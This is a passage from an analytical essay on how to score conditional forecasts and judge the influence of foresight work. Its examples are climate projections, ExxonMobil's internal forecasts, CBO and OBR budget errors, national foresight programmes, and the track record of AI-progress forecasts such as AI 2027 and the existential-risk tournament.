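Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change in temperature. The table shows some of these scores.

| Projection | Skill, direct comparison | Skill, per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen (1988), high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
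| Hansen (1988), "most plausible" | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen (1988), drastic cuts | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report (1990) | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The adjustment left the average unchanged and made several of the oldest projections look worse, so it doesn't simply excuse modellers. Some models from 1970 were too sensitive because they assumed that the air warms at once, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb. Their forcing was also too low because they left out every gas except carbon dioxide. These two errors cancelled, so the projected temperatures came out about right.

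The method fails on the scenario with drastic cuts, which assumed that forcing would stay roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, a planet keeps warming for years after forcing levels off, so the warming per unit of forcing looks too large. Hansen used the same model for all three scenarios, and it passed the adjusted test on the other two. Dividing by forcing works when actual forcing resembles the projected path, but it is much less informative when actual forcing differs greatly from that path.

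Two other features of the study make the models look a little better than they were. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which widens the error margins and makes the adjusted test easier to pass, so part of the rise from 10 to 14 may come from the easier test. "No change" is also a weak baseline for the later projections. It was reasonable in 1970, when many people thought the world had been cooling, but by the 1990s anyone could have extended the warming trend. Even so, these are some of the best long-range forecasts on record, and the adjusted test shows that most of them were accurate because they correctly estimated how much warming a given forcing would cause.

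The method works because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. If a model correctly predicts the warming from the forcing that occurred, that is evidence that it would also have been right for somewhat more or less forcing. The grid agency can't test its forecasts this way, because an accurate forecast of attacks on a protected grid provides little evidence about how often attackers would have succeeded against an unprotected one.

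### ExxonMobil's private projections

Outsiders can use the same method on a company's forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. One internal briefing, from 1982, was labeled "proprietary information for authorized company use only".

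| Test | Counting each projection | Counting each graph or table once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Per unit of forcing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The paper's headline claim, that 63–83% of the projections were accurate, comes from the top row. The average skill score was 67% on both tests, and slightly higher for the models company scientists built or ran themselves (72% and 75%). Those scores are close to the 69% that Hausfather and colleagues found for academic and government models.

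Whether a projection passes this test depends partly on how much uncertainty the company's scientists reported. Both graphs that failed the direct comparison lacked error bars, which gave them a smaller margin for error, while a projection with wide error bars could pass easily. The 1982 projection narrowly failed the test although its skill score was 82%.

Four of the 16 projections came from outside research that ExxonMobil's scientists had only reported, and academics co-wrote nearly all the models behind the rest. Unsurprisingly, then, the company did about as well as everyone else, and the results are better evidence of what it knew than of special forecasting skill. The sample also includes only documents that have become public.

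The researchers disclose in their paper that two of them advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. This involvement is a reason to check their choices, but they took the scoring method from an earlier study unrelated to ExxonMobil, so they had less freedom to pick a test that suited them.

In Murphy's terms, these forecasts had high quality but poor consistency with the company's public statements. In 2000 its chief executive wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". Someone who scored only the company's public statements would have missed its best forecasts.

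### Budgets under current law

Budget offices make conditional forecasts every year. By statute, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must assume that current laws stay as they are when it projects revenue, spending and the deficit. Congress needs this baseline to work out what a new bill would cost.

When the year is over, CBO adds the estimated effects of any later laws to its original projection and compares the result with what happened. Suppose it projected a deficit of $1,000 billion, then estimated that a new tax cut would add $100 billion, and the deficit turned out to be $1,150 billion. The error is $50 billion, the difference between the actual deficit and the adjusted projection of $1,100 billion. That error includes any mistake CBO made in estimating the cost of the tax cut.

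CBO doesn't try to predict decisions by the president's administration either, but it counts their effects as errors because they are hard to separate from everything else. In 2025, customs duties brought in $195 billion rather than the projected $76 billion, almost entirely because the administration raised tariffs. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection missed revenue by 6% and the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. Excluding customs duties, the errors were 4% and 0.3%. The average error in CBO's past deficit projections is 1.1% of GDP.

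RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cited the 6% miss as evidence that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". More than a third of that miss came from customs duties, which depended on a question CBO had not tried to answer. But leaving out customs duties isn't a perfect correction, because tariffs also affect company profits and therefore revenue from other taxes.

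CBO has not always treated policy changes the same way. It counted the 2025 tariffs as error, but it left a court ruling on student loans out of its score for 2023 (Swagel 2024, *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*). Even after the adjustment for new laws, its projection for 2023 underestimated the deficit by 3.9% of GDP. A scorer should decide which policy changes to remove before seeing how the choice affects the score, or publish both versions, as CBO did for 2025.

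In 2019 the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* argued that CBO's projections would be much more accurate if they assumed that current policies continue, even where the law says they will expire. That assumption would probably give readers a better idea of the deficit to expect, but it would hardly improve CBO's adjusted score, which already accounts for any law that extends an expiring policy.

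The law requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to explain its forecast errors every year, and its recent forecasts show how hard it can be to separate the effects of policy from everything else. It forecast that the economy would grow by 2% in 2025, but growth was 1.4%. According to GB News' *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*, the OBR said it might have been too optimistic about the economy before the government's new measures, about the effects of those measures, or about both. The growth figure alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Climate scientists measure the forcing independently of the forecast, but a budget office has to rely on its own estimate of what each policy did.

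Budget offices have a great advantage over most foresight bodies because they make the same kinds of forecasts repeatedly. CBO could tell from its projections for 1984 to 2023 that it was less accurate at longer range and tended to overestimate deficits.

### AI questions with a measurable input

Scoring an AI forecast the way climate scientists score theirs requires that someone other than the forecaster can measure the input. The forecast should affect the outcome almost entirely through that input, and the link between input and outcome should be steady enough that we can learn about other paths from the one that occurred.

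| Question | Possible input | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How well will AI models do on a given test? | Computing power used to train them | Developers find ways to do more with the same computing power |
| How much electricity will AI data centres use? | Number and type of chips installed | Owners may not reveal how heavily they use the chips |
| How many AI-enabled cyberattacks will succeed? | Attempted attacks and the state of defences | Victims notice only some attempts, and attackers change their methods |
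| Will people lose control of an advanced AI system? | None that anyone can measure well | There is no record linking any input to the outcome |

Computing power is the closest match to forcing. Suppose a foresight body forecasts that AI models' failure rate on a test, now 80%, will halve with every tenfold increase in training computation, and that developers will use 100 times as much within four years. It therefore forecasts a failure rate of 20%. Developers then use only ten times as much, perhaps because a government restricts chips, and the failure rate falls to 40%. The body's forecast of the outcome was wrong, but a scorer should still give it credit for correctly forecasting how the failure rate depends on computation, as Hausfather and colleagues did for Hansen.

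If the failure rate instead falls to 22% with only ten times the computation, the forecast looks excellent only because two errors nearly cancelled, as in the climate models of 1970. The body overestimated the computation and underestimated how much developers would improve their methods. Such improvements are the main weakness of using computing power as an input. A forecast that attracts investors may lead companies to buy more chips, which the scorer can measure. It may also attract researchers who find better methods, and the scorer can't easily separate their contribution from the progress that would have happened anyway.

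Forecasts of electricity use are easier to score because engineers know how much power each chip draws, but electricity use matters less to most people who worry about AI. For rare disasters, a foresight body can still make its forecasts conditional on something observable, such as whether developers complete a named set of safety tests before release. That would make its claims clearer and let a scorer check whether the condition was met. But if developers ran the tests and no disaster followed, the forecast for a world without the tests would be as hard to check as the scaremonger's 95%.

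## Measuring whether foresight changed agendas and decisions

Nobody can fully score a forecast for 2055 until 2055, but a government that pays for foresight will want to know much sooner whether the work changed anything. An agenda-setting effect is a change that a foresight report causes in what decision-makers discuss, fund or regulate. Many people who run foresight programmes think this effect matters more than accuracy.

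There is a reasonable case for judging foresight by its influence on decisions. If forecasts gain value only by influencing decisions, as Murphy argued, an accurate report that nobody reads is worth nothing to the government that paid for it. Scenarios can improve a plan even though they make no claim that a scorer could mark right or wrong. Effects on decisions also appear sooner than outcomes, since a budget may change within two years of a thirty-year forecast. *Foresight evaluation*, BetterEvaluation's online guide for evaluators, recommends telling clients that foresight can't predict the future and that its influence on decisions is a more important result.

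*The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) distinguishes three ways foresight can influence policy. Foresight can inform policymakers by giving them findings, advise them by helping to turn the findings into a strategy, and make a policy easier to carry out by building networks and shared aims. An evaluator can look for the first two in official documents, but networks leave few written records.

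### Four national programmes

Havas and colleagues found only four public evaluations of recent national programmes to draw on.

| Programme | Year of evaluation | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | 2004 | More long-term thinking, but little effect on research priorities |
| Malta, 2002–04 | 2005 | A pilot project met its goals, and an updated research strategy followed |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | 2005 | Little sign of influence on political decisions |
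| UK, from 2002 | 2006 | New work within existing research programmes, but few new programmes |

Malta's organisers said in advance what would count as success, including changes to the text of the National Development Plan. That made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Civil servants told the evaluators of Sweden's programme that its main report came out too late to affect the government's research bill, and some readers thought the report favoured one political party.

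All four evaluations took place within three years of the programme, which may have been too early. In 2007 Hungary's government approved its first science and innovation strategy, which cited the foresight programme's visions of the country's future. An evaluator in 2004 couldn't have known about that. But the longer an evaluator waits, the more other things could explain a change in policy.

### Tracing ideas into policy documents

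The Hungarian evaluators found statements from the programme, sometimes copied word for word, in government papers on transport, health and the environment. Copied wording is good evidence that an official read the report, but weaker evidence that the report changed the policy, because officials also borrow convenient text to describe decisions they have already made.

Researchers at NISTEP, which runs Japan's Delphi surveys, tried tracing on a larger scale. *Trends in White Paper Policies on Topics Rated Important in Technology Forecasts* (Kishimoto, Yokoo and colleagues, 2016) compares the 938 topics that experts had rated most important, out of 9,079 in ten surveys, with about 2,500 policies from the government's science and technology white papers.

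The two lists differed in their mix of fields. Life sciences made up 34% of the top topics but only 14% of the policies, while energy and the environment made up 12% of the topics and 33% of the policies. This doesn't prove that the government ignored the experts. The researchers suggest that large projects, such as those in nuclear power, take up much of the policy list, and a count of policies doesn't measure how much money each one received.

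They followed one field, regenerative medicine, in more detail. In the eighth survey, from 2005, experts expected that by 2015 there would be a way to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells. They gave the topic an importance score of 71, well below the 85 needed for the survey's top tenth. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto did it with mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007. The government then paid for research centres and began to loosen its rules on stem cells.

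Kishimoto and colleagues point out that the survey listed the technology before anyone had made it work. But the new policies came after the discovery, and the government had started a large project on regenerative medicine in 2003, before the survey. The case therefore provides no evidence that the survey influenced policy. Comparing topics just above and just below the top tenth would be a better test.

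### Britain's flood report

The strongest evidence that foresight influenced a government comes from Britain. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) reviewed eight projects from the government's Foresight programme, using about 50 interviews, a survey and counts of web references to each report. A 2004 report on flooding and a 2007 report on obesity had the most influence, and one on the electromagnetic spectrum had the least.

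The government published a new flood strategy in 2005. Like the Foresight report, it combined physical defences with softer measures such as financial incentives. The Treasury also increased spending on flood protection. The flood project was the only one of the eight for which the evaluators found a specific effect on a Treasury decision.

The size of that effect is much harder to establish. The evaluators inconsistently report that spending rose from £500 million to £800 million a year, and that it rose by £200 million, to a total of £800 million over three years. Government bodies had also been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the Foresight team used much of their work. One official estimated that Foresight's research had been "30 to 40 per cent significant" for the strategy.

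A percentage like that has no clear meaning. Suppose the Treasury would have paid only if it had both the Foresight report and the government's earlier modelling. Removing either one would have meant no extra money, so each has a 100% share and the shares add up to 200%. If either would have been enough by itself, removing one would have changed nothing, and both shares are zero. We can't tell from the official's estimate which case is closer to the truth.

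The attribution problem gets worse when the same people do the foresight and advise the government. Lead researchers on the obesity project also helped run the panels that oversaw the government's obesity strategy, and they might have given much the same advice without the project. Havas and colleagues quote an official verdict that "some or all of the successful outcomes" might have happened without Britain's foresight programme, either in part or later.

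BetterEvaluation suggests that when a change had several causes, evaluators claim only that the report contributed to it. To support that claim, an evaluator should be able to show who read the report, what they changed afterwards and why other explanations don't fully account for the change. The flood report meets this standard fairly well, since several officials named the same ideas borrowed from it without prompting.

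### Asking the people involved

Much of the British evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Foresight commissioned the evaluation, and most survey respondents were academics, who do most of Foresight's research. One researcher said that the Department for Transport had used a project's scenarios in its business planning, but Dunleavy and colleagues could not find anyone at the department to confirm it.

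Their methods also produced conflicting results. Charities and campaign groups referred to the flood report on their websites more than any other sector, yet survey respondents thought the report had affected that sector least. 57% of respondents were "not sure" how the programme as a whole had affected such groups.

Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of domain experts on impact of foresight on policy-making*, surveyed scientists and engineers, who had less reason to exaggerate. They had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1995 and 2007, three of them Delphi surveys. Only 16% thought their exercise had had a strong or moderately strong effect on policy, while 43% called the effect weak or moderately weak. About 80% said the effect was inadequate. Yoda worked at the institute that ran the Delphi surveys, so these unflattering results are more believable than praise would have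 been.

However, Yoda received only 577 replies, with response rates of 13% to 28% across the exercises. Some respondents had to recall events from more than ten years earlier, and most had no direct view of policymaking. Those who had followed the news for signs of influence gave higher ratings, perhaps because they knew more or because they cared more about the exercise.

The survey dates are a reason to doubt these perceptions. The second round of the sixth Delphi survey took place in December 1996, five months after the government had adopted its first five-year science plan. The seventh survey finished only three months before the second plan. Only the eighth came well ahead of the next plan, yet its participants rated its influence at 2.70 on a five-point scale, barely above the 2.47 from participants in the sixth. The surveys may have had their effects elsewhere, or the participants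 may not have known what the planners had read.

Users' ratings of a foresight report can be just as unreliable. In 2000 NISTEP polled companies that had bought the report on its sixth foresight survey, and about 60% of the 175 that replied found it valuable for planning research. But the poll covered only buyers, and companies that expected the report to be useless presumably hadn't bought it.

### Do better companies simply do more foresight?

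Comparisons are easier among companies than within a country, which has only one national government. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in late 2008 and checked their performance seven years later. They asked managers how complex and changeable their markets were and how well developed their company's foresight was. They called a company "vigilant" if its foresight matched what its market required, and about 36% of the companies met that standard.

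In 2015 the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%. They made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of companies in each industry and 24% of the least profitable fifth. Their market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Rohrbeck's university announced the study under the headline *Corporate foresight improves company performance*.

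The evidence is too weak to support that headline. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 companies and got usable answers from 83, with profit data for 70 and market values for only 42. The 63% seems to represent ten companies out of sixteen. Rohrbeck and Kum used no formal statistical test and counted any gap of more than 15% as significant. Managers also rated their own companies' foresight, and many of them worked in foresight or a related area.

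Rohrbeck and Kum tested the objection that successful companies can afford more foresight. They found that in 2008 the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones, which counts against it.

That result weakens the objection but raises another problem. A company in the bottom group can only stay there or rise, while one in the top group can only stay or fall. If vigilant companies started lower, more of them would have risen even without any effect from foresight, because companies often recover from a bad year, and 2008 was a very bad year for some.

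Recovery alone would probably have brought the vigilant companies back to the average, not above it, so they may have had a real advantage. That advantage might have come from foresight, but it might also have come from heavier research spending or new managers who arrived after the poor results. Rohrbeck and Kum didn't control for past performance or research spending, and they recommend that future studies do so. Their results justify a larger study, but they aren't a good reason to expect higher profits from setting up a foresight unit.

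### Governments still measure capacity more than effects

Official bodies still describe the evidence on foresight's impact as thin. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* lists underdeveloped evaluation among the obstacles to using foresight in government. A report for Britain's Government Office for Science refers to a "limited evidence base" on that impact.

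A government's capacity for foresight is easier to measure than whether foresight changed its agenda or decisions. The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Preparedness* (2024) rates 30 countries on this capacity from 1 to 10. But a government can have a skilled foresight unit and ignore it. Maharjan writes in a United Nations policy brief that most such units remain isolated from the government's main decisions.

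### Influential forecasts can be wrong

Even conclusive evidence that a forecast influenced decisions would not show that the forecast was good. The Foresight report *Tackling Obesities* (Government Office for Science, 2007) projected that 60% of men and 50% of women in Britain could be obese by 2050. Three months later, the government published an obesity strategy that drew on the report. It also funded a National Obesity Observatory, at about £784,000 a year.

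According to Straight Statistics' *New report rewrites the obesity trends*, the same modelling team later added three more years of data and cut the share of teenagers it expected to be obese in 2020 from 19% to 6% for boys and from 30% to 9% for girls. At least one forecast in each pair must be badly wrong, but the original report had the same influence on the 2008 strategy whichever was wrong.

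The projection was conditional, so people could have made it wrong by heeding its warning. The Government Office for Science repeated a year later that it described what would happen "if current trends continue". But Straight Statistics points out that 22.1% of men in England were obese in both 2002 and 2009. The rise among men had therefore paused before the report came out, so the warning can't have started the pause. The 2050 figures may still prove right, since obesity has decades left to rise.

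### Is a debate worth having if the forecast is wrong?

Defenders of foresight can reply that a mistaken forecast may still start a useful debate. Yoda cites a Japanese practitioner who thought Delphi surveys mattered more for showing researchers a direction than for being correct. Havas and colleagues report that many people value the new contacts and shared goals more than the reports, and approvingly describe this as creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

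Participants in foresight exercises often report benefits. The 62 people who answered the Hungarian evaluators' survey put longer-term thinking and more work across disciplines among the most important effects. In Sweden, nearly all participants enjoyed taking part and felt they had learned a lot. These answers are probably sincere, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision. Havas and colleagues concede that very little is known about whether participants change their views or stay in touch. The networks participants form seem to last mainly when someone keeps funding them.

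A foresight programme could test whether its debates have a lasting effect by inviting more people than it has room for and choosing the participants by lottery. A year later, an evaluator could ask both those chosen and those left out whom they consult and which options they considered for a recent decision. If the two groups' answers were the same, the debates probably had little lasting effect.

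A fair test would also compare foresight with a cheaper alternative, such as an ordinary conference. According to a briefing for the UK Parliament, Britain's first foresight programme cost more than £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and the time participants gave was probably worth even more. In 1995 the Royal Society asked for an independent cost-benefit analysis before the government repeated the programme.

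Opening up debate can be valuable even when the numbers are wrong, but this defence still depends on accuracy about which subjects deserve attention. Ministers have limited time, so a debate about one danger takes attention from others. The Dutch council deserves credit for raising climate change in 1977 because it turned out to matter. A debate about a passing fear might have been just as lively but much less useful.

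### Why influence needs its own entry

Suppose a ministry gives two foresight bodies marks out of 100 for accuracy and for influence, then adds each body's two marks together. The first gets 90 for accuracy and 20 for influence, and the second gets 40 and 80. The second wins by 120 to 110 because the government often acted on its poor forecasts. Multiplying the marks makes this worse, because the second body then wins by 3,200 to 1,800.

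Both methods give credit for influence itself, even though acting on a bad forecast can do more harm than ignoring it. They also reward exaggeration, because if an exaggerated forecast alarms a minister into acting, the body that made it may gain more marks for influence than it loses for accuracy.

*Towards FET Concept* (Afanasyev, Cervantes and Meissner, 2014) separates the effectiveness of a foresight exercise, meaning whether it achieved its goals, from the validity of its results. Keeping the two separate also helps with scoring. A reader can take a forecast's Brier score more or less at face value if nobody acted on the forecast, but the score needs correcting for the forecast's own effect if a government or an industry changed course because of it, as may have happened with some AI forecasts.

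The entry for influence should be a short description instead of a mark. For the flood report, the entry could note that the Treasury raised spending, that officials partly credited the report, and that the government's earlier modelling might have led to the same decision.

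## Forecasts about AI: their record and their effects

Many forecasts about AI have short deadlines, so a scorer can already check a good number of them. But people who build, fund and regulate AI read them, so some forecasts may have affected the outcomes they predicted.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, by the end of 2027. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

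AI 2027 states that its goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to score the scenario as a forecast. But 2027 was only the year its forecasters thought most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who spreads their probability over twenty years can consider 2027 the most likely year and still give it far less than a 50% chance.

### How the authors graded their first predictions

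*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, compares the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. It uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. The table shows some of the predictions.

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
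| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the authors estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories, and the figure ranged from 58% to 66% depending on how they combined the categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

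Suppose, for example, that the seven predictions about computing power all score 100%, and the other eight, spread over four categories, all score 50%. The average score is then 73% across the 15 predictions, but 60% across the five categories.

The choice affects what the grade implies about the future. Suppose the scenario puts a milestone at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. The milestone would take 36 months at 58% of the scenario's pace, arriving in spring 2028, or 25 months at 84%, arriving in May 2027.

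The forecasters gave computing power less weight because they can directly observe what AI models can do. That reason is sensible, and the weighting lowered their own grade. But they explained the weights in the same post as the results, so readers can't tell whether they would have chosen the same weights if computing power had fallen behind. A forecaster could avoid this doubt by publishing the weights with the forecast.

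In grading themselves, the forecasters also had to decide what their original forecast had been. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. An outside grader would probably have scored the published curve.

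The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. When AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. It later explained that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year, so the grade was arguably too harsh. One author told Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the grade mostly reflected this revised estimate of the level of uplift, not its rate of growth.

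Suppose a forecaster believes that AI speeds up research by 20% and predicts 40% a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 5% and 22%. The speedup has grown by two percentage points from the forecaster's mistaken starting point, which is 10% of the predicted 20-point growth. It has grown by 17 points from the true starting point, which is 85% of the predicted growth. The first percentage shows how far reality is behind the forecast, and the second is a better guide to how fast the speedup is growing.

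A multiplier also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, only faster or slower, so it can't describe a race that is closer than expected or a government that reacts differently. The authors judged these claims in words rather than numbers and found most of them on schedule, though they admitted that one long passage was already true when they published it. They didn't compare their predictions with a baseline, such as extending the trends of early 2025, so the grades don't show how much the scenario added beyond those trends.

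Stories are also easy to match with events afterwards. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists several parallels between the scenario and later events. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that had contributed more cautious estimates to the original project. Some of the parallels are close. The scenario said that training AI to write code would also make it a good hacker, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability it gained as a by-product of general improvement. Other parallels are looser, such as FutureSearch's comparison between "AI safety sympathizers" losing their jobs inside the scenario's leading company and the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. FutureSearch concedes that a story's accuracy is hard to judge, because it couldn't measure how many details were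 right or how close they came.

### The grades since February

The grade has since risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A change in method could explain part of the rise, because AI Futures Project had dropped its older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The benchmark predictions had done badly and the computing power predictions mostly well, so the net effect of dropping them isn't obvious.

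The largest error in August was about public attention. In the scenario, AI mattered much more to the public by then, but the survey the authors used showed no progress, and they wondered if they had picked the wrong measure. They also called the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

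In November, one measure moved ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reached five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast underestimated the speed-up and had a Brier loss of more than 0.92.

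The November result concerns one company and depends on an imprecise estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but thought people were reacting to them too quickly. He argued that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. He also suspected that some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments.

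Daniel Kokotajlo's AI forecasts got later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In January 2026, his median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Sensible forecasts should move in both directions, because anyone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. But the last forecast before an event will usually look best, so a scorer should keep and score every dated version.

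*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It gives each major prediction a verdict instead of measuring a pace. Three were on track, one (that open-source models would fade) was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

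### Almost everyone expected too little

A single scenario can't show whether its authors were unusually good or bad forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

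| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Coding tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
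| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

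He blames two mistakes for his forecasts being too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who treats it as a gain of only two points will greatly underestimate the next gain.

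"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement, however. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI judged the median right or fairly close on three other tests, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. According to AI Futures Project, a 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 81%. One-year forecasts can evidently be good even when progress is fast.

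Most people, including Todd, were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. His comparison therefore shows that people underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but it provides little evidence of how well they judged its effects on society.

In mid-August, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions for 2026. Five covered easier tasks, each given an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year, and five covered harder ones, each given a 20% chance. The forecaster concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

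The count is also compatible with good calibration. AI had probably completed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, producing a publishable mathematics paper. If the probabilities were right, the forecaster should expect four easy successes and one hard one by December 31. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish good calibration from a modest underestimate.

### The existential-risk tournament

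The largest formal test began before ChatGPT existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

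| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If a scorer treats these as four yes-or-no events that all happened, the superforecasters' average Brier loss is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Forecasting 50% for each event would have given a loss of 0.25. The experts deserve credit for being less wrong, but neither group expected these outcomes.

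Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This makes it less likely that the AI result arose because superforecasters always expect too little change.

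The typical participant also failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend baseline. These baselines did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. At least on this evidence, a government can't settle an argument about the risk of human extinction by checking who was right about benchmarks. More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030.

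### Leaders who forecast their own products

Company leaders look like some of the best forecasters by Todd's count, but they know about models the public hasn't seen and can help their forecasts come true. They decide how much to spend, which abilities to work on and when to release a product. If a chief executive predicts a new model by June and then moves staff from other projects to finish it, the forecast is accurate because the chief executive had the power to make it so.

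Anthropic has gone further than most companies by making its forecast official. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 the company told the White House it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant, among other things, systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic is trying to build such systems, benefits if investors believe they are close, and was advising the government on AI policy at the time. Even if the date proves right, the forecast will be weaker evidence of foresight than the same forecast from someone with no influence over the company.

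A scorer could separate foresight from control by asking company leaders to forecast things they can't decide, such as a rival's test scores or the effect of AI on unemployment. Success on those questions would be better evidence that they can judge the risks of AI than success in forecasting their own products. The difference matters less to someone who only needs to know when a product will arrive.

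### Investment, races and regulation

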